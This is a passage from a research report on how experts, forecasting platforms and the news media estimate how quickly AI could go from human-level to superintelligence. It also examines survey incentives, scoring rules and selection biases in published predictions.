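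The experts' estimate hardly moves, which is stranger, because if automated research drives an explosion, learning that AI can do the research should make one much more likely. The deadline may partly explain this. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027. If AI overtook researchers only at the end of 2027, after a year of ordinary progress, the remaining five years' worth of progress would have to fit into 2028. Someone could therefore answer 5% while expecting a dramatic takeoff in 2029 or 2030.

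The experts may also have doubted that doing well on projects is the same as doing a researcher's job. They considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could *replace* human researchers, although some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Neither group thought it would mean much if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day. Many already expected that to happen by 2027, and one participant pointed out that the benchmark doesn't capture novelty or open-ended planning.

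The groups disagreed far more about what acceleration would do to the world. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were divided on whether it meant AGI. They expected human intervention and physical and technical obstacles to prevent anything as drastic as energy use doubling in a year or a disaster on the scale of COVID. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that progress had become ten times faster.

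There were only 18 participants, and their answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing one or two people could have changed these medians considerably. METR describes the findings as only suggestive and does not claim that its experts represent the field. They were invited for their experience in research or in forecasting AI, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. The 20% happens to equal the AI Impacts median for dramatically faster technological progress within two years of HLMI, but the starting points are too different for either number to confirm the other.

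### Economic growth after rapid progress

The superforecasters in the pilot doubted that much faster AI progress would quickly transform society, and most economists seem to agree. For a March 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger and colleagues surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. They used the same kind of slow, moderate and rapid scenarios as LEAP, but asked people for their own probabilities. On average, the economists gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030.

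Participants also forecast economic growth, first with no assumption about AI and then under each scenario. With no assumption, the median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year in every group, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Under the rapid-progress scenario, the experts expected about 4% and the economists 3.5%. An economy doubles in size in about 28 years at 2.5% a year, and in about 20 at 3.5%. Growth of 3.5% would be a big improvement, but the United States grew at similar rates after the Second World War.

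These forecasts are well below what some economic models imply. Karger and colleagues explain in their review of earlier work that if AI automates research as well as production, growth can drive further growth and keep accelerating. The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined the arguments and put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. The forecasters in the survey gave more weight to history. They mentioned the slow adoption of earlier technologies, an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure and likely government responses.

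The 3.5% figure is not evidence against a fast takeoff. The economists were told to assume that AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, and were asked what would happen to the economy next. Someone could expect an intelligence explosion inside AI companies and still expect hospitals, builders and courts to change slowly. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about the effects of very capable AI, and less because they disagree about how soon it will exist.

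Still, 3.5% is surprisingly low for a world in which robots can help in any home or factory and AI can do most jobs as cheaply and reliably as people. Many respondents may have found the scenario hard to take literally and fallen back on familiar growth rates. They were at least less certain under the rapid scenario, since their forecasts spread out much more than without it.

LEAP asked a similar question in June and July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%, fast enough to double an economy in about seven years. Growth that fast is much closer to what people mean by an explosion, and headlines about the 5% figure would leave it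 out.

The panel's experts mostly doubt that takeoff will be fast, but they think rapid progress would be more dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 1% chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 if progress is slow, and a 5% chance if it is rapid. Both optimists and pessimists explained that faster progress leaves less time to adapt.

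### Why the groups of experts agree

In the interviews by Field and colleagues, company researchers saw a clearer path to automated AI research than academics did. LEAP found almost no such divide. Across its first three waves, the institute compared every pair of expert groups on every question about AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would have done so by chance. Karger and colleagues likewise found that the differences between their groups were small compared with the disagreements within them.

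One explanation is that "industry" means something different in each study. The company researchers Field and colleagues interviewed all worked at a frontier AI company or had left one. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even if all 20 expected an intelligence explosion by 2030, the industry median would still come from the other 56.

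The two studies also asked about different things. LEAP's first three waves covered general AI progress, AI's use in science and its adoption by society. A researcher at Anthropic and a professor could agree on how many taxis will be self-driving in 2030 but disagree about whether AI will soon design its own successor. If insiders know something that outsiders don't, it is more likely to be about the companies' internal research than about self-driving taxis.

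The way LEAP asks its questions probably also narrows the gap. Every participant sees the same background information and, where possible, the same historical figures, and the payment scheme rewards accuracy. In open conversation, people are freer to repeat what others in their profession believe. If the gap shrinks when people have to commit to numbers, part of it came from how they talk about AI rather than what they expect.

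The interviews may have exaggerated the divide because so few people took part. LEAP's groups are several times larger, so its finding about the general pace of AI progress deserves more weight. But the divide over automated research, which matters most for takeoff, could still be real.

However, groups can agree and still be wrong. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best score on a hard coding benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that superforecasters underestimated the past 18 months of progress even more than AI experts did, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

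## Open forecasting platforms and prediction markets

The Forecasting Research Institute chooses the people on its panel, whereas anyone can join an open forecasting platform. The best known for AI is Metaculus, where users have been forecasting the time between a weak form of AGI and superintelligence since 2021. In late July 2026 their median was 28.1 months. This measures something rather different from takeoff speed, so it does not make up for the lack of a direct forecast from the panels.

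### How Metaculus and Manifold combine forecasts

Metaculus users give a probability for a yes-or-no question, or spread their probability over a range of dates or amounts. Metaculus combines these forecasts into a "community prediction" based on the median, with more weight on recent forecasts. Users need no qualifications, and a contributor to the online discussion *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions* says most of them lack expertise in the subjects they forecast. Users also choose which questions to answer, so the AGI forecasts come from people who find AGI interesting and think it can be forecast.

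Metaculus rewards accuracy with points and, like LEAP, uses a scoring rule under which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* rejects the simpler idea of awarding points equal to the probability a person gave to the actual outcome, because someone who believes in an 80% chance would then do best by saying 100%. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, which penalize confident mistakes severely. If one person gave 1% to an event that happens and another gave 0.1%, the second person's penalty is 50% larger. Under squared penalties, the two would do almost equally badly. Metaculus also averages each person's score over time, so forecasters benefit from updating promptly.

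Manifold is a prediction market, a label Metaculus rejects for itself in *Less Noise, More Truth*. Its users trade shares with a play currency called mana. A share pays one mana if the event happens, so a price of 0.29 mana implies a 29% chance, and anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can expect to profit by buying.

Metaculus users can't give their forecasts more weight when they are confident, as Manifold traders can by staking more. A critic quoted in *Metaculus and medians* objects that an ignorant user therefore gets as much weight as an expert. The advantage is that one absurd forecast barely moves a median, however sure its author is.

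### The question about takeoff

In December 2021 a user called casens asked Metaculus users how many months would separate the first weak AGI from the first superintelligent AI. The forecast has moved a good deal since late 2024:

| Date | Forecasters | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 283 | 42.2 months | 12.1 to 141.6 months |
| July 2025 | 320 | 29.9 months | 8.2 to 120 months |
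| October 2025 | 332 | 32.8 months | 9.5 to 135 months |
| Late July 2026 | 357 | 28.1 months | 8.5 to 117 months |

An early forecast, made when the community expected general AI in 2038, was only about 10 months. Forecasters have therefore revised their estimates both up and down. The range is more informative than the median, running from under nine months, which would leave governments almost no time to react, to nearly ten years. In July 2025 Metaculus also showed a 1.2% chance of superintelligence within about a day of weak AGI and a 12.1% chance that it would take more than 50 years.

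What the 28 months measure depends on where the interval starts and ends. Metaculus has a separate question about when "weakly general" AI will arrive, and *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* quotes its criteria. A single system must be able to do all of the following:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award in an old chatbot contest.
- Score at least 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to.
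- Do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play.

A system could do all this and still be useless as an AI researcher. The end point is far more demanding. Under the definition quoted in Grilo (2025), *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, a superintelligent AI can do any task people could do in 2021 as well as the best of them, including Nobel-calibre science and top-level sport. The AI may design separate robots for football and brain surgery, and it may take up to a week to learn a task.

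Superintelligence in this sense is only a little beyond the high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in Grace's surveys. The Metaculus interval therefore ends roughly where the surveys' questions about an intelligence explosion begin. The Metaculus community gives a little less than an even chance that the interval will last under two years, while the median researcher in 2023 gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of HLMI. Someone could accept both figures by expecting AI to reach the level of the best people quickly and improve slowly after that.

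Like HLMI, the main question includes physical tasks, so an intelligence explosion in software could be over before the question resolves. A related Metaculus question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), asks about a superintelligent "oracle", usually understood as a system that answers questions and does not act in the world. Its median was 22.4 months in October 2025, about ten months shorter than the main question's. The lack of a robotics requirement may explain the difference, but only 240 people had answered.

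Metaculus users have also forecast how fast the world economy will be growing five years after AGI. Their median forecast is 7.4% a year, which would double the economy in just under ten years. This is well above the 3.5% that economists expected for the United States under rapid AI progress, but only 35 Metaculus users made a forecast.

### Why subtracting the dates doesn't work

Far more people forecast when AGI will arrive. In late July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters put the first weakly general AI at September 2027, and about 1,900 put the first general AI at November 2030. To count as general, an AI has to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, assemble a model car with robotic hands, and do very well on tests of knowledge and programming. By early December, the forecast on Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* had moved to 15 April 2030.

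It is tempting to subtract the July dates and conclude that forecasters expect a takeoff of about three years. That would be wrong even if the definitions marked the right start and end. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds:

| World | Weak AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2036 | 9 years |
| B | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| C | 2035 | 2037 | 2 years |
| **Median** | **2028** | **2036** | **2 years** |

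The median dates, 2028 and 2036, are eight years apart, but the median gap is two years. The 2028 date comes from world B and the 2036 date from world A, and no world has an eight-year gap. Subtracting the average dates, 2030 and 2034, does give the average gap of four years, but Metaculus reports medians. Finding out how long people expect the gap to be therefore requires asking them about it directly.

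*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* raised this problem with real figures. The two dates were then 57 months apart, but the direct question about superintelligence had a median of 25.8 months. This is odd because an AI that can do everything the best people can do should also pass the tests for general AI, so superintelligence should take at least as long to arrive. The mismatch remained in July 2026, when the dates were 38 months apart and the direct forecast was 28 months.

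One commenter pointed out that the difference between two median dates need not equal the median interval, so the figures could come from consistent forecasters. Others suggested that different people answer each question, that some forget to update, or that too few users care enough to correct a mismatch. All of these are plausible. Five times as many people forecast the dates as the interval, so exact agreement between the two groups would be surprising.

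### Rewards that arrive too late

Metaculus's takeoff question closes in 2150 and is scheduled to resolve in 2200. It could resolve much sooner if superintelligence arrives, but until then forecasters' scores don't depend on the accuracy of their answers to it.

*Scoring Rules* points out that rewarding forecasters by profit discourages them from forecasting long-term questions. Suppose a share that may pay $1 in ten years costs 50 cents, and a trader is confident it is worth 60 cents. The expected gain is 20% over the decade, or about 1.8% a year. A savings account might easily pay more, so the trader leaves the price at 50 cents despite thinking it is too low.

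People who bet that superintelligence will arrive soon may also be unable to enjoy their winnings. Grilo offered to bet $10,000 that superintelligence, as Metaculus defines it, would not arrive by the end of 2028. One reader who expected superintelligence to go badly replied that they would either win the money and be dead, or survive and have to pay. Grilo suspects that people turn the bet down because they don't really believe in short timelines. A later deadline would raise their chance of winning, which could make up for some doubt about payment. At even odds, with a 60% chance of winning and an 80% chance of then being paid, the expected profit is 8% of the stake. But Grilo concedes that no deadline would be late enough for someone sufficiently pessimistic.

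The effect on a market price could be large. A trader might think superintelligence by 2028 is 50% likely, but expect money to be worth half as much to them if it arrives. That trader should pay no more than about 33 cents for a share that pays $1 if superintelligence arrives by then. If most traders thought this way, the price would imply about a 33% chance, even though they believed the chance was 50%.

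Metaculus points have the same weakness. They are valuable only if people still care about forecasting scores, so a user motivated by points would focus on being accurate in scenarios where takeoff is slow. Nobody knows how many users reason this way, and many probably forecast for fun and report what they believe.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest that included superforecasters and AI experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes how the contest used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions, rewarding people for predicting what other forecasters would say. This let the organisers pay out without waiting decades, but it gave participants a reason to stay close to the consensus even when they thought it was mistaken.

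Metaculus has a similar problem because users can usually see the community prediction. Metaculus staff have acknowledged that a user who always copied it would score well for accuracy. The company hides the prediction for an initial period, which helps, but these AGI questions have been open for years. Some of the 1,900 forecasts for general AI are probably near-copies of others, so the median reflects fewer than 1,900 independent judgments.

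### Disputed definitions and thin markets

Even forecasters who agree about the future of AI may disagree about how a question will resolve. A commenter on Grilo's post argued that a system that clearly isn't a general intelligence could pass every test for weak AGI. Capable systems may also fail to qualify because nobody has tested them on an Atari game. The weak AGI question was still open in July 2026, when Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code. Since the takeoff question relies on weak AGI, a dispute about that term could leave the length of takeoff unclear even after superintelligence exists.

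Manifold's users have tried looser rules. In one market, traders bet on whether Manifold will declare AGI and superintelligence within six months of each other. Monthly polls of users determine when each has arrived, and the polls deliberately leave AGI undefined. This avoids arguments over Atari games, but traders have to predict how other users will use the word. When the market opened, a third of those polled already thought weak AGI existed. Another market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, left the decision to "industry experts", and one user refused to bet because they considered such experts biased.

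Some of these markets have few traders. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question and its criteria. In April 2026 it had 23 traders, and its expected date was 2036, several years later than the Metaculus median that summer. This is partly because Manifold's figure is an average, and a small chance of a very late date raises it. But with so few traders, one person with strong opinions and a lot of mana can also move the price, and others have little to gain by moving it back.

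### Frequent updates and public records

These platforms have advantages over surveys. The newest published answers to the surveys by Grace's team date from October 2023, but Metaculus users can update their forecasts the day a new model comes out. Anyone can read a question's rules, some of which are bad, and see how the forecast has moved. Metaculus also scores its users on questions that resolve, so people can check their track records. According to Metaculus, though, its crowd has historically done only modestly better than blind guessing on AI questions.

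The public history is useful because it shows how firmly the community holds its views. In early 2020 the median for weakly general AI was about 2051, and by 2023 it was January 2026, as The Decoder reported. After that it stopped getting closer:

| When users forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2 years |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2 years |
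| June 2026 | June 2028 | 2 years |
| Late July 2026 | September 2027 | 13 months |

For a year and a half, forecasters kept predicting that weakly general AI was two years away. They may have learned that the remaining tests were harder than they had thought, or that nobody was in a hurry to run them. The forecast for general AI moved just as unevenly. On Metaculus, it was April 2030 in February 2025, had moved to June 2033 by October, and is now back at April 2030. Any one of these dates alone would give little idea of how easily the forecast could change.

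Critics argue that nobody has shown crowds can forecast an unprecedented technology years ahead. This objection is strongest for takeoff, because no question about the interval from AGI to superintelligence has resolved. Accuracy on elections or next year's benchmarks may not carry over.

Better forecasters may not help much in predicting takeoff speed. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. But researchers still have to find out how well they do on conditional questions, which ask what would follow if some other event happened. Every forecast of takeoff speed is conditional, because it concerns what would happen after someone builds an AI that doesn't exist yet.

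## How the media report expert opinion

Few people read survey papers or follow forecasts on Metaculus, so most of the public learns what experts think from journalists, who choose whom to quote and which number to put in the headline. Researchers study these choices through content analysis, sorting many articles into categories and counting them. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that large-scale research on how people talk about AI is still fairly rare. None of the content analyses described here counts claims about takeoff speed. The closest studies count whom journalists quote and how often articles mention extinction or superintelligence.

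### Whom journalists quote

The most lopsided result is for the New York Times. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) analysed a sample of the newspaper's AI articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. The other 33% came from government, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Barakat doesn't give the number of articles. A story about a company will naturally quote the company, so the 67% figure doesn't mean that two thirds of the people quoted on the future of AI worked in the industry.

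A larger study found a more even balance. For *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025), eleven coders read articles published in eight American, British, German and Swiss newspapers between November 2020 and November 2022. They found at least one interpretation of AI, such as a promise of economic growth or a warning of disaster, in 1,588 articles, and recorded who had offered it. Journalists supplied 62.6% of the interpretations, business people 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. Of the interpretations that didn't come from journalists, business people supplied about 36% and scientists about 31%.

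Zai and colleagues also ran the articles through software, which ranked politicians first at 32.8% and put journalists at only 14.6%. The software counted people whose names appeared as the subject of a sentence, whether or not they had expressed a view on AI, and it missed most of the reporters. Studies that rely on automatic name counts can therefore give a badly wrong picture of who is expressing views on AI.

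Industry already dominated coverage of AI in 2018, when the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* examined eight months of reporting by six British outlets. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics.

An article's tone is correlated with the sources it uses. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded whether each article mainly stressed the benefits or the drawbacks of AI.

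| People quoted in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The people with a stake included university researchers who praised systems they were building, as well as company employees. The table doesn't prove that such people made the coverage more positive, since journalists also pick sources to suit the story. For example, a reporter writing about a wrongful arrest has less reason to seek out an enthusiastic developer. The same pattern may not hold for takeoff, where people such as Jack Clark and Dario Amodei both build the technology and warn about it.

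Journalists may also be too trusting. In SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, the researcher Felix Simon says journalists tend to take developers' claims at face value, and the journalism professor Marisa Porto says outlets rarely go back to check whether a product worked as described. If outlets treat forecasts the same way, readers will hear about bold predictions but never learn how they turned out.

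### How often extinction and superintelligence appear

Counts of articles suggest that doomsday stories were a small part of AI coverage, although critics often complain that it is full of them. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, for example, describes the media of 2023 as flooded with doomsday scenarios and mentions a TIME cover with the words "The End of Humanity".

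Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the broadest count in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find and classify the harms mentioned. Of the 16,312 articles that described a harm, 7.24% (about 1,180) mentioned an existential risk, such as human extinction or loss of control over AI. These were under 3% of the whole collection. Half of the articles about harms covered social risks such as job losses and political manipulation.

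These figures are approximate. When the team compared GPT-4o's labels with its own on 1,060 harms, the model had put 14.6% of them in a plainly wrong category. Paywalls also kept many articles out of the sample. Each article counts once, whether it is a magazine cover story that millions see or a short item in a local paper, so doom could be rare in the count but still prominent in what people remember.

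*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same team, found that 20% of American articles about AI harms mentioned "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That figure can easily mislead, because the category covers both a chatbot with weak safeguards and an AI that wipes out humanity. Left-leaning outlets mostly wrote about the first kind of problem and right-leaning outlets about the second.

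Before ChatGPT, elite American newspapers hardly discussed superintelligence. Vicsek and colleagues found that the 208 articles they studied almost never used that term or "artificial general intelligence", and journalists who did use them tended to be critical. Only five articles were mainly about the future, which left little space to discuss takeoff speed.

Coverage has since become more fearful. The media analysis firm CARMA reviewed 3,481 articles from the third quarter of 2026 and found fear in 38% and excitement in 32%, the first time fear had been more common (Doglu, 2026, *AI Reputation in Media*). In that quarter, company employees published "Pacing the Frontier" and Hinton and Bengio signed the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the change may partly reflect what experts were saying.

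A fearful tone in news coverage is a poor measure of expert concern, because some newspapers are negative about many subjects. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to analyse articles published by 12 English-language news organisations between January 2022 and September 2024. They estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in China, India and the Middle East. But 41% of North American articles about other subjects were negative. A North American reader could therefore conclude that experts are alarmed about AI, even though the coverage of AI is less negative than the coverage of other subjects.

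### From survey result to headline

The 2023 survey by Grace's team reached the news in January 2024, mostly as a story about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls that the headlines were all variations on a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Reporters rendered that one result in quite different ways:

- The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* correctly reported that a majority of respondents gave a chance of 5% or more.
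- FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) kept "at least" in the headline but dropped it from the text, which put almost 58% of respondents at 5%.
- Business Insider wrote that almost 58% considered the threat to be "around 5%" and that most researchers didn't think such outcomes very likely.
- IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called the 5% a mean, although it was the median.

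Dropping "at least" matters because between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave a chance of 10% or more, so only a minority of that 58% can have meant something close to 5%. The same number was also presented as both reassuring and alarming. In IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024), Grace was asked whether 5% was good or bad news and called it "totally bad news". Scientific American's headline erred in the other direction by stating as fact the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's disputed criticism of how the survey framed its questions. Gizmodo was more careful and quoted the survey team's warning that expert predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

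The survey's dates made news again when the paper appeared in a journal in October 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* put the earlier date in the headline and mentioned 2116, the date for automating all occupations, further down. It attributed the difference to a long lag between technical feasibility and social change. This is a misreading, because Grace and colleagues had told respondents in both questions to "think feasibility, not adoption". It also obscures the fact that two similar questions produced dates 69 years apart. PYMNTS described the survey as released that month without mentioning that the answers were two years old.

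At least one outlet, DailyAI, gave both dates in its coverage of the original results. But a headline usually has room for only one, and 2047 is more exciting than the later date. Adamczewski's combined estimate of 2073 would have been a fairer choice.

Both dates concern timelines. The survey's most direct evidence about takeoff speed comes from its questions on an intelligence explosion, which don't appear in the PYMNTS story. The paper's abstract leaves them out too, so a reporter in a hurry could easily miss them.

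This result is also hard to report well. The median respondent gave an "even chance" that the argument for an explosion was broadly correct, which a careless writer could turn into "half of AI researchers expect an intelligence explosion". But the even chance is a probability, not a share of researchers. If all of them had answered 50%, the median would be the same, and none would think the argument more likely right than wrong. An accurate report would also have to mention the much lower figure for rapid change within two years of human-level AI.

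Some of these errors start with the research organizations. The Forecasting Research Institute at first misdescribed its panel's answer about the "rapid" scenario in its announcement, so a reporter who copied the announcement faithfully would have been wrong.

### Famous warnings and two-sided debates

A fair test of whether a famous person's warning gets more coverage than a survey of thousands of researchers needs a warning and a survey that address the same question and come out at about the same time. Grace's paper and the Statement on Superintelligence, which five Nobel laureates signed, come close because both appeared in October 2025. But the survey results had been public for almost two years, and the statement contained no forecast. A difference in coverage would therefore be weak evidence about whether fame increases coverage.

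Indirect evidence suggests that fame affects which experts the media mention, even among scientists. In 2019 the Reuters Institute found that mentions of the 150 most-cited academic experts on AI in British and American news stories were concentrated on a very small number of well-known scholars. A reader who sees Hinton quoted in five articles may mistake one expert's opinion for agreement among several.

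The media can misrepresent experts through false balance as well as drama, by presenting two sides as evenly matched when they are not. Barakat found that the New York Times usually cast experts from outside the industry as sceptics or contrarians, whatever they had said. It called company staff "AI experts" but described a professor at Berkeley as an "outside expert". Roth (2026), in *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, makes a related complaint about reporting on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

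Both insiders and outsiders include people who believe in AI progress and people who doubt it, so describing the debate as believing insiders against doubting outsiders would be inaccurate.

A debate between Hinton and LeCun would also mislead viewers, who might reasonably conclude that about half the profession expects an intelligence explosion and the other half rules it out. Many researchers give a sudden takeoff perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, but that opinion makes for a less interesting debate. AI researchers disagree widely about takeoff and neither man's view is a fringe one, so inviting both would not be like giving a climate change denier equal time with a climate scientist. But it would be a mistake to leave out everybody in between. How often journalists make this mistake is unknown, because none of these content analyses compares the balance of views on takeoff in the news with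 the balance in surveys.

### What readers come to believe

Single news items can change what people think about AI risk. In the experiments in *AI x-risk in the news*, participants read or watched one item and then answered questions about threats to humanity. Items from The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time were among the more effective at raising awareness of extinction from AI. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in those outlets, compared with 55% and 62% for Fox News across two items. The CNBC, CNN and Time items also featured well-known people or professors, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the outlet from that of the speaker.

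*The next media fueled moral technology panic* combines repeated surveys of the same people, starting soon after ChatGPT's launch, with an analysis of the news about ChatGPT. The aim is to find out how exposure to that news changes people's awareness of the chatbot, their feelings about it and their view of its effect on society.

Neither study measures what people believe about expert opinion. Someone can become more worried about extinction after watching Hinton on CNN without forming any idea of how many researchers agree with him. A fairly cheap experiment could test this directly by showing one group a famous scientist's warning and another an accurate report of a survey, then asking both what share of AI researchers expect a fast takeoff.

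## Selection effects: who speaks and who answers surveys

Journalists can quote only people who are willing to talk, and survey researchers can count only people who reply. If people's beliefs about AI affect whether they talk or reply, selection effects will distort both news coverage and survey results, even if every journalist is careful and every speaker is honest.

### Why the public hears early dates more often

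AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, which dates from 2015, gives several reasons why people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to say so publicly than people who expect it late:

- People like to voice beliefs that they think others don't share. "Homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", though that probably doesn't reflect what most people believe. Very late dates should benefit from this too.
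- Near events worry people more. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has a stronger reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers probably prefer the more alarming book.
- Negative predictions often go unrecorded. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. A database of AI predictions listed Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction and left out Kapor's.
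- Optimists enter the field. People who think AI will progress quickly are more likely to make a career of it, and the public then turns to them as experts.

Negative predictions can also go unrecorded without anyone making a mistake. Suppose ten authors write books about life in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 will write about it. A reader of all ten books would find five predictions, all for dates before 2050.

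These reasons concern timelines, and not all of them apply to takeoff speed. A fast takeoff is surprising and alarming, so people who expect one should be more inclined to speak. Negative predictions probably go unpublished even more often, because hardly anyone writes an essay to say that AI will keep improving at an ordinary pace. Chollet, for example, argued against an intelligence explosion in reply to people who had already predicted one. But optimists entering the field need not bias expert opinion toward fast takeoff, since an optimist can easily expect human-level AI soon and gradual progress after that.

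### How large the bias might be

AI Impacts tried to measure the difference between public statements and surveys. It used a collection of predictions commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. According to the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and doubtful entries, added a few predictions it knew of, and ended up with 65.

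The team compared these statements with seven surveys of similar people. Three surveys had medians within the range of the statements. One median was two years earlier, and the other three were 7, 11 and 23 years later. The team very roughly estimated that public statements put human-level AI less than a decade earlier than surveys do.

That estimate is weak. Two of the seven "surveys" were sets of interviews that also counted as public statements, so some of the same data is on both sides of the comparison. Some of the recorded dates are also probably too late. If someone is asked whether AI will exist by 2060 and says yes, the database records 2060, even if that person expects it in 2030. The true difference could therefore be larger than the estimate.

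AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* uses the same data to estimate how much earlier people expect human-level AI if they have chosen to work on AI. The dates in the table are the median years by which people thought human-level AI would be more likely than not.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
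| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers is 18 years. AI Impacts treats this as a probable upper limit on the bias and attributes most of it to the AGI researchers, because they are the smaller group. For example, if they make up a tenth of all AI researchers and expect AI 18 years earlier than the rest, on average, then the average for the whole profession is 16.2 years later than the AGI researchers' average but only 1.8 years earlier than the other researchers'. This reasoning assumes that the profession's average is unbiased, which is in dispute. AI Impacts concedes that the AGI researchers may simply know more.

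The groups had 13 and 16 people, so a few different speakers could have moved either median by years. The statements are also more than a decade old. A similar estimate for takeoff speed would need a collection of public statements about takeoff, sorted by who made them, and a survey of similar people on the same question.

### Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet error

In an earlier and better-known analysis of the same collection, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) started with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They attributed 62 of the 95 to experts and 33 to non-experts, and found that 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the others put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that expert predictions were "indistinguishable"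 from those of non-experts.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. It did have a column for "expert authority", one of eight labels for how a person had arrived at a prediction. This label was applied to 62 predictions, the same as the supposed number of experts.

The "expert" label seems to have meant that a prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, while an outsider who deferred to a researcher could count as an expert. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on AGI, were classed as non-experts. Kurzweil and I. J. Good were in both groups because they explained some of their predictions but not others. This overlap makes similar predictions from the two groups less surprising.

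Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the speakers' actual fields:

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The dates predicted by experts and non-experts look quite different, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The correction shows only that the original paper hadn't compared the two groups. It doesn't show that experts predict better, since even a sound comparison of dates would have measured whether the groups agree and not which of them is right.

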